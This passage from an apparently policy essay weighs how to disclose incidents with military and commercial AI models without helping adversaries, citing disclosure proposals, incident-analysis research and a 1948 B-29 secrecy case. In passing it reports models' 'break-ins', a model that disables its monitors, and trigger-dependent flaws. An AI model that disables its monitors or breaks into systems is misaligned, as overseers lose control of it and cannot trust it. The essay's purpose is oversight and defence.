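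*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a process for reporting dangerous AI abilities rather than accidents. A developer or tester that found a model could help with cyberattacks, for example, would tell a government coordinator, who would then alert the agencies and companies best placed to defend against them. This approach is promising for classified incidents because the finder wouldn't have to tell the public first or guess who needs to know. For classified incidents, the coordinator would need cleared staff and a way to rewrite Secret reports for uncleared recipients.

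Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that public accounts of incidents usually lack the evidence needed to explain an agent's behaviour, such as logs of its activity and details of the tools it could use. In 2026, rerunning old transcripts led Anthropic to change its explanation of its models' break-ins, which supports their argument. However, the most useful evidence is also the hardest to declassify.

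In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Members could use the agreement to pass an unclassified warning to each other quickly, but it does not oblige the Pentagon to provide one.

### Would the reports help adversaries?

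The most serious objection is that a report can reveal a weakness even after officials have removed every secret from it. An enemy who reads that a model sometimes disables its monitors can search for that type of fault, which is much easier than searching for any fault at all. The military may also need months to update isolated networks, during which the enemy would have the advantage.

A central collection of reports would attract spies. In January 2024, hackers got into a system where the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency kept chemical plants' security assessments. The agency found no evidence that the hackers took data, but it warned that they might have seen some. A database of unfixed faults in military AI would be at least as tempting, so its full records belong on a classified network, open only to people who need them.

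The objection is weaker for a flaw in a commercial model. A foreign intelligence service can buy access to the same model and test it for as long as it likes, so silence mostly keeps the information from hospitals, small companies and others that can't afford such tests. The objection is stronger if the flaw exists only in a government version or appears only in response to a specific trigger. The cleared office could withhold the trigger and still publish advice, such as not letting agents control the software that monitors them. Users can follow that advice before the developer has a fix, which matters because retraining a model does not always remove a fault.

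Some claims that disclosure would help an enemy will turn out to be exaggerated. In 1948, an Air Force B-29 testing secret equipment crashed in Georgia, killing nine people. When three widows sued, the government refused to hand over the accident report, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. A victim's daughter found the declassified report in 2000. It described an engine fire and missing heat shields but revealed little about the secret equipment. In 2005, an appeals court still declined to reopen the case, reasoning that details of the B-29 itself could have been sensitive at the time.

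Nobody could test the government's claim until the report became public half a century later, too late to help the widows. Reports of AI incidents need to come out sooner. Under Obama's order on classification, information normally stays secret for ten years if officials can't set an earlier date, though they can choose up to 25. The Pentagon replaced Claude on its classified networks in well under a year, so a report about one model's behaviour may lose most of its value to an enemy within two or three years. Officials could schedule a review for that point when they first classify the report.
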